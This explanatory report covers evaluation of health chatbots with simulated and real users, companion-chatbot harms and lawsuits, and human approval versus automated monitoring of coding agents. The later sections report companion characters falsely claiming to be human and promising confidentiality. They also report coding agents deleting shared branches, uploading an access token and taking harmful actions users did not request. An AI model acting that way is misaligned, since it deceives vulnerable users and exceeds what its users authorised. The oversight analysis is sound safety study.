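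The simulation was too optimistic, and it also barely showed which scenarios were hardest for people. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. One likely reason is that instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. It could recognize most of these conditions unaided, which probably helped it report the relevant facts and accept the right suggestion.

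Researchers have found similar gaps outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. The simulated customers were wordy and uniformly polite. They often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers'. The paper describes such simulators as an "easy mode" for the systems they test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and began to narrow it by combining pairs of simulators that behaved differently.

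Better simulators may be possible. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the model's instructions did not close the gap in behaviour, but retraining it did. The paper also found that ranking search systems by a model's relevance judgements gave nearly the same order as ranking them by human assessors' judgements. So a developer might use models to compare two products even when the models imitate customers poorly.

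For health advice, it's hard to know when simulated users are realistic enough. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, points out that there is no agreed standard of realism. Transcripts of talk therapy are a poor comparison, because people write to chatbots much more directly than they speak to therapists. The paper also warns that simulated users may reproduce stereotypes of the people they are supposed to represent. A developer would therefore still need conversations with real patients to check the simulation.

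### What a better model can repair

Bean and colleagues collected their data on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. These models are now old, and newer ones know more medicine and reason better. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether people using them would also do better.

Some of the 2026 evidence still leaves out the users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used written cases to test its advice on how urgently patients need care. According to the physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the product recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care. *Evaluation format, not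 only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the test format. If so, tests without users can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

Google has tried AMIE, a conversational system, on real patients. AMIE interviewed people who had come to a primary care clinic with urgent concerns and suggested possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was high and that its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Physicians watched all 98 chats and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison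 group and took place at one hospital. Its patients had also already decided to seek care, which is the decision many of Bean and colleagues' participants got wrong.

There is more direct evidence that software can improve this decision. Cotte and colleagues tracked both what patients intended to do and what care they got after using a symptom assessment platform, and found that patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately (summarized by Cheng, 2026, on the website 2 Minute Medicine). Few researchers have measured what patients go on to do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms is based largely on their stated intentions.

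Missing facts are the easiest problem for a better model to fix, because it can ask for them. Suppose someone reports feeling shaky and unwell. If one side of their body is also weak, they need emergency care, but if they skipped lunch and felt better after eating, they may need only simple advice.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot at Google to ask such questions. They tested several versions on people with health questions of their own. An early version placed its questions inside long answers. Only one of ten participants answered them directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then put the questions in the conversation and moved the answer to a separate column. In a comparison with 130 people, participants found this version more helpful and better tailored to their situation than an ordinary chatbot,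 but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study measured satisfaction, not whether participants reached the right conclusion.

An assistant that asks questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people answers to everyday problems, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Two of every three answers broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. These participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 for the others. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% against 61%) but also more of the flawed ones (52% against 39%). They were especially likely to accept a flaw in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked them about.

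These figures give a rough idea of how much the questions have to improve the answers. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong without the questions, and e′ the share that are wrong with them. Users then accept fewer wrong answers only if

**0.52e′ < 0.39e**

so the questions must cut the error rate by more than a quarter. A good medical interview could well do that. But Zheng and colleagues did not study medical decisions, and some of their participants rejected flawed answers for reasons of taste, without noticing the flaw.

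Even a model that asked all the right questions would not fix the second loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, which is that participants named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models mentioned one. Suppose a better model mentioned one in 95% of conversations, as the old models did when given the full scenario. If participants still named one only half as often, about 47% of them would do so, roughly the same as in the control group, which had no chatbot. A model could raise this share by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but people would then be more vulnerable when the recommendation was wrong.

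Users also cannot report what they do not know. Ranji notes that ChatGPT Health did better when the written cases included vital signs or laboratory results, which people at home often don't have. A model can ask for a blood test result, but the user may need to see a doctor to get one.

### Testing with real people in different circumstances

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a diverse group of real users before release. The test would measure what people decide to do after the conversation, which affects their health more directly than the quality of the model's reply. It could start with invented scenarios, where a mistake hurts nobody, and gradually become more realistic. Success in the invented scenarios would not be enough for release, because participants read their symptoms from a page and are not in pain or afraid.

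Paying participants need not cost much. Bean and colleagues paid theirs £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, excluding the seven doctors' time and the researchers' own work. Delay is a bigger problem, because their results came out about 16 months after data collection ended, by which time developers had replaced the models. A company testing its own product could move faster because it would not have to wait for a journal, but it would have to repeat the test when it changed the model.

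A test on average users can still miss people for whom ordinary advice is dangerous. Advice to eat less and exercise more may suit most people who want to lose weight, but it could harm someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating the same reply for users in different circumstances. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, with factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness in mind.

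Another AI model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each particular user. It rated the replies as safe for a generic user, at about 5, but rated the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. Ratings for users of low vulnerability were the same as for the generic user or slightly higher, so an average over everyone could hide the danger to the most vulnerable.

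Users might protect themselves by telling the chatbot about their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts to each question. They tried the facts professionals considered most relevant and those regular chatbot users said they would most likely mention. The two groups mostly chose the same facts. Adding them raised the ratings for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without knowing who the user was.

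The agreement between professionals and users may be misleading. The users ranked facts from a list, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted, and people don't always do what they say they would. More than half of the opening messages that Bean and colleagues read were incomplete, even though the participants had the facts in front of them.

The ratings also need checking, because Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the AI judge with human experts. A judge told that a user is ill and in debt might give almost any advice a lower score. The researchers consider the direction of the effect more reliable than its size. Experts could rate a sample of the replies to determine how much of the drop is real, but this would be slower and more expensive than using the AI judge alone.

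Evaluators also have to choose which users to represent, because nobody can test every combination of illness, income, age and family situation. A random sample includes too few of the people at greatest risk. If 2% of adults had a particular vulnerability, a study the size of Bean and colleagues' would include about 26 of them, or six or seven in each of its four groups. Kempermann and colleagues suggest prioritizing highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations, partly because those who cannot easily reach a professional may rely on chatbots most. A developer could over-represent these people in its sample and report their results separately.

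To choose well, evaluators need to know who asks for advice and what they disclose, and much of this is in private conversations. Some users donate their chats to researchers, but these users may not resemble those who keep their chats private. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that the EU's Digital Services Act could give approved researchers access to such data if regulators classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The people whose conversations would be most useful for these tests, such as those with serious illnesses or debts, may also have the most to lose if the data leaked.

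## Companion chatbots and users who believe them

A companion chatbot plays a character that talks with its user like a friend, a partner or a therapist. Its maker usually adds a notice that the character is not a person, and terms of use that bar children or forbid certain topics. These safeguards assume that the user is an adult who remembers the character is fictional and stops using the chatbot when it does harm. Doing this is harder than checking medical advice, because users have to watch their own state of mind while the chatbot may be affecting it.

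The best-documented case is Character.AI, an app on which people talk to characters created by the company or by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. The app had over 20 million monthly users, according to a complaint the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed against the company.

### Notices that the characters contradicted

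Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had used the company's chatbot app for ten months. The app displayed a line in small type that read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia alleged that the line was hard to see and that the characters contradicted it. Her lawyers opened a test account as a 13-year-old, and the app recommended a character called Mental Health Helper, which told them it was a real person and not a bot.

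Many adults would take a character's claim to be real as part of its role, like an actor's line, but to do so they must apply the notice to the very sentence that denies it. Other design features also worked against the notice. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Garcia's case lists her allegations that characters used fillers such as "Uhm" and displayed moving dots, as if someone were typing. Until August 2024, the app was also rated suitable for children of 12, so relying on a notice that works only for adults idealized the app's users from the start.

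Characters also made promises that the terms of use contradicted. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms told people their chats were confidential, while both companies' terms let them use the chats for purposes such as marketing. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

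After Garcia sued, the company announced a revised disclaimer on every chat, changes to the models that minors used, better detection of prohibited messages and a notification after an hour on the app, according to The Verge (2024). The disclaimer and the notification again relied on users reading them.

### What the court decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim in the case, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed. She was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so she took the plaintiff's allegations as true and decided only whether they would support a legal claim.

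The company's main defence was freedom of speech. It argued that the suit "would violate the public's right to receive protected speech", as Courthouse News quotes its motion. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as such. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's replies.)

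The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. Conway separated what the characters wrote from how the company had built the app, and allowed the product claims only to the extent that they arose from the design. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. A company can change all of these without asking the user to be more careful.

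Under Florida law, a person who did not read a product's warning label cannot blame an injury on a missing or inadequate warning. The defendants pointed out that Garcia had not claimed that she routinely read software warnings or used parental controls. Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. A company may therefore rely on users to read its warnings when it claims that its product is safe, then benefit in court if a user would have ignored them. A defective design claim avoids this problem because a design can be defective whether or not anyone reads the warnings.

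Other families sued. Doe (2025), a Texas mother who testified to the US Senate under that name, brought the second American product liability suit against an AI company over harm to a child. Character.AI settled several of these cases in early 2026. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, notes that they reportedly included Garcia's case and suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. As a result, no trial tested whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Conway's order shows only that such claims can survive an early challenge.

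### Terms of use as a defence

People also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and partly blamed his "misuse" of it. Under the company's terms, users could not ask for advice about suicide or self-harm and were not to treat the output as their only source of truth, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also said that Raine had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed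 to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI's point about his earlier history is serious, since a court has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. The terms of use are a weaker argument, at least as evidence of safety. A rule against discussing suicide protects only users who know it and follow it in a crisis. Minors can also generally withdraw from contracts, as Garcia's lawyers did on her son's behalf, so the terms may be least binding on the users who most need protection.

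A user can break a rule and still behave as the company should expect. OpenAI's defences included "unforeseeable use", but by October 2025, a month before it replied to the suit, the company had published its own estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. Lawyers often list every available defence, however, and the question in court is what OpenAI could foresee before Raine died.

### How many people are affected

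OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in how it measures them could change the numbers considerably.

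These figures count people in distress who talk to ChatGPT, but don't show how many were in distress because of it. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them.

Surveys of companion use give very different totals, partly because they define it differently. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. In a May 2026 survey, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social involvement with AI, with uses ranging from entertainment to company when they felt lonely (Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

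Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion did too. Almost half of the Australians who had a relationship with an AI called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

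Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The pattern could arise even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones use a companion, compared with a quarter of the rest. Then 33% of users are lonely (100 of 300), compared with 14% of non-users (100 of 700).

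A common cause is also plausible. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study in which young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

Even an experiment may not show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so this result is a correlation. To measure the effect of use itself, researchers would have to assign the amount at random or include a group without a chatbot.

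However, the correlation already matters for the design of safeguards. If companion users are lonelier than other people, for whatever reason, a company shouldn't design safeguards for someone of average resilience.

### Keeping minors out

The most drastic redesign stops people who are likely to be harmed from using the product. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s but still let them use other features, such as making stories with characters.

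A ban doesn't depend on children's judgement, but enforcing it requires identifying which users are children. Asking for a date of birth relies on users answering honestly, and Common Sense Media calls this method ineffective. Character.AI therefore announced that it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside verification services. Such checks can require a photograph of the user's face or an identity document.

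Software that estimates users' ages can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. State attorneys general say that Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Suppose the software correctly identified 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 10% of the adults. It would miss 210,000 minors and flag 1.89 million adults, as many as the minors it caught. Each of those adults would have to prove their age or lose access. These error rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever adults greatly outnumber minors.

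Age checks also create records that others can steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them in disputes over their age. Linking an account to a passport could seriously harm someone who discusses sexuality or illness with a companion chatbot. A company can reduce this risk by having an outside service confirm only that the user is over 18 and then delete the document.

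It's hard to measure how well a ban on minors works, because a child who passes as an adult is recorded as one. Independent testers could have teenage volunteers try to get past the age check. Even a perfect check would not protect vulnerable adults. Humanoid Liability lists seven suits against OpenAI from November 2025, several of which concerned adults.

### Parents, pauses and crisis messages

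After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. This moves oversight from the child to a parent, who has to know about the product, connect the two accounts and respond well to an alert. Even attentive parents may not know enough to do this. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's parents noticed his decline, took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, but neither they nor the therapist understood the part the app was playing. Teenagers with neglectful or abusive parents have even less to gain, and an alert could put some of them in danger.

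Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it recognized 90% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so about seven of every eight flags would be mistakes. That error rate matters little if a flag only displays a helpline number, but it would be intolerable if each flag sent a message to a parent or the police. Trained staff at OpenAI review possible cases before the company alerts parents, which should reduce false alarms but means that strangers read some of a teenager's most private conversations.

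A helpline message barely inconveniences other users, but it only works if the user calls. If OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is right, Raine's case shows that repeating the message may achieve little, though one case can't show how many other people such messages have helped. The system may also fail to give the message. OpenAI acknowledged "moments where our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", in a statement quoted by ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, and said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which attached users tend to have.

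A chatbot that detects a crisis could end the role-play or offer to connect the user directly to a trained person, instead of giving a telephone number. Either would require less of the user. To find out whether a referral works, a company would need to know how many people reached help. A helpline could count callers who came from the app without recording what they had told the chatbot.

A notice after an hour suggests a break, which the user can dismiss, while a hard limit ends the session whatever the user thinks. A hard limit can still fail. Garcia alleged that her son had used other devices and a new email account to get back onto the app. A limit also applies equally to an adult writing a long story and a teenager who cannot stop. A sudden cut-off may itself distress someone who has become dependent, so a gradual reduction seems safer. Before Character.AI banned open-ended chat for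 minors, it limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the time.

### California's repeated reminders

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, made several of these measures law. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is not one. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

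The reminders are the part that most resembles the old notice. They may help a child who is confused about what the character is. They help less when someone knows the character is a program and feels attached to it anyway. The earlier experiment with labels on a flattering chatbot also suggests this. A reminder could even hurt a lonely user by telling them that the companion they confide in isn't a person.

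The three-hour threshold is another weakness, because a teenager who chats for two hours after school and two more at night may never reach it. The duty also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, so a minor who entered a false date of birth may get no reminders, and a company that doesn't check ages has fewer obligations. Combining the law with age checks would close this gap but bring back the privacy problems of those checks.

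The crisis protocol and the limits on sexual images depend less on users reading a notice, because they require the operator to change what the system produces. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will measure how often the safeguard was triggered, but not how many people it helped. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that the system is flagging more people by mistake.

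### The sale of the conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users' conversations were among the assets for sale. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. A judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named the investment firm Octave Advisors, reports Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The attorneys general of 42 jurisdictions opposed the sale, and the terms of the opening bid placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had a right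 to the data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of the winning bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International (2026). Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or their data would be transferred. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

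Excluding minors protects them without requiring them to do anything, but the company can only leave out accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and no age check caught it, their chats would go to the new owner with everyone else's.

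## Approval prompts for coding agents

Users of coding agents have to read a command and decide whether it should run. This looks easier than judging their own state of mind, as users of companion chatbots must, because the command is on the screen and many of them are professional programmers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 systems that pause for a person's approval, most of which prompt for one command or call at a time.

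This design relies on the approver to read every request, and a mistake can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents had deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

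There are more measurements of this approver than of most other overseers, largely because Anthropic has published data on Claude Code, its coding agent.

### How often users approve

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the March article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. The company interprets these rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

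A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. If 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. So users do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so these rates don't measure how much danger users catch in either case.

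Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) and those who didn't (67%). Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

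Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The data are self-reported, the sample doesn't represent all developers, and a correlation can't show that knowledge makes people careless. But the results suggest that a warning about dangerous commands is unlikely to be enough.

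Some users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, so those sessions had no approver.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in that script, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

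Software that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

### The test with a planted command

To measure a catch rate, an experimenter has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

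Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation for the testers' decline, though part of it may arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue within the session can't account for most of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so a break that fully restored their attention would only bring their catch rate back to 17%.

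The tester and the check together stopped only 6 more commands than the check alone. Anthropic published that figure and the number of commands that only the check stopped (800), and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

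Together, the check and the testers stop 943 commands, six more than the check alone, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught the commands that the check missed at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught six, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

### What the test leaves open

The code did not belong to the testers, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they may not have known which files mattered. A developer working on a real project might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch than many real ones.

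Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because the check is part of its product and lets agents work longer without interruption. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic describing the risks with the check as far lower than with "the average human reviewer". That comparison doesn't show whether the check is safer than a careful reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. But the comparison was not randomized. Developers may prefer manual approval for risky work, such as work on a live database, and this alone could produce a gap. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so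 they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

The check does worse on some real cases than on the planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from its employees' sessions, each of which went beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

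In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the check detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. A user who tells an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users are better placed to judge what they agreed to, because they know what they meant. The tester study could hardly measure this advantage, since the testers had no plans of their own for the project. The six extra catches may therefore understate what the code's owner could add.

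### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose that an agent requests approval for 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates from the tester study, the number of dangerous commands that run is

**measured reviewer: 10 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6**

**automated check: 10 × (1 − 0.89) = 1.1**

**imagined reviewer who catches 95%: 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5**

A designer who plans for the imagined reviewer will choose the person over the check and expect about one-seventeenth of the harm that the measured reviewer would let through. To beat the check, a person has to catch more than 89% of the dangerous commands, or more than 83% if the check performs as it did on the 52 real cases. Some developers may manage this, but none of these studies has found a group that does.

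The check also stops some harmless commands. When Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate it would block about 40 harmless commands in the example. This is a minor problem if the agent can find another way to do the same thing, as Anthropic says it usually can.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. A user can also let it work, watch what it does and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, suggests that users move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about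 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, which bears on the legal oversight duties governments are introducing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical. It stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and even the experienced users left the agent alone in about 91% of turns.

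In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A higher interruption rate is therefore good evidence that people are following the work, but weaker evidence that they are catching dangers.

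Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes the user can undo, but it doesn't help once the agent has deleted a file that had no backup or published a password. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. If that is roughly right, watching could be enough for most of an agent's work, and prompts could be kept for the irreversible actions.

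### Fewer and larger decisions

One redesign is to have agents request approval less often, with each request covering more work. The coding agent Devin, for example, requests approval of its plan before it starts and then of the finished code change. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they think harder about these broader requests.

But an agent can do harm while carrying out a plan the user approved. A harmless plan to free up disk space, for example, can lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions. They suggest that the agent complete a logical unit of work before showing the changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. This suits edits to code, which a developer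 can reverse, but the user has to review an email or a payment before the agent sends it.

Letting users set rules in advance can also reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

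People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The second group, with only ten prompts, blocked 53.9%. The group that set its own rules received about 11 prompts on average and blocked just under 40%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about.

Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions in this experiment. This may be because 18 prompts in an 11-minute session cause little fatigue, so the result is weaker evidence about developers who face hundreds. The groups also weren't fully comparable, since Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. Some approvals were probably sensible. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't require the call, but few travellers would mind it.

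In the second group, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a clear warning might have led participants to approve fewer. Still, an automated check that refers every suspicious action to the user depends on the person whose inattention it was meant to make up for.

### An automated check as the default

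In August 2026, Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

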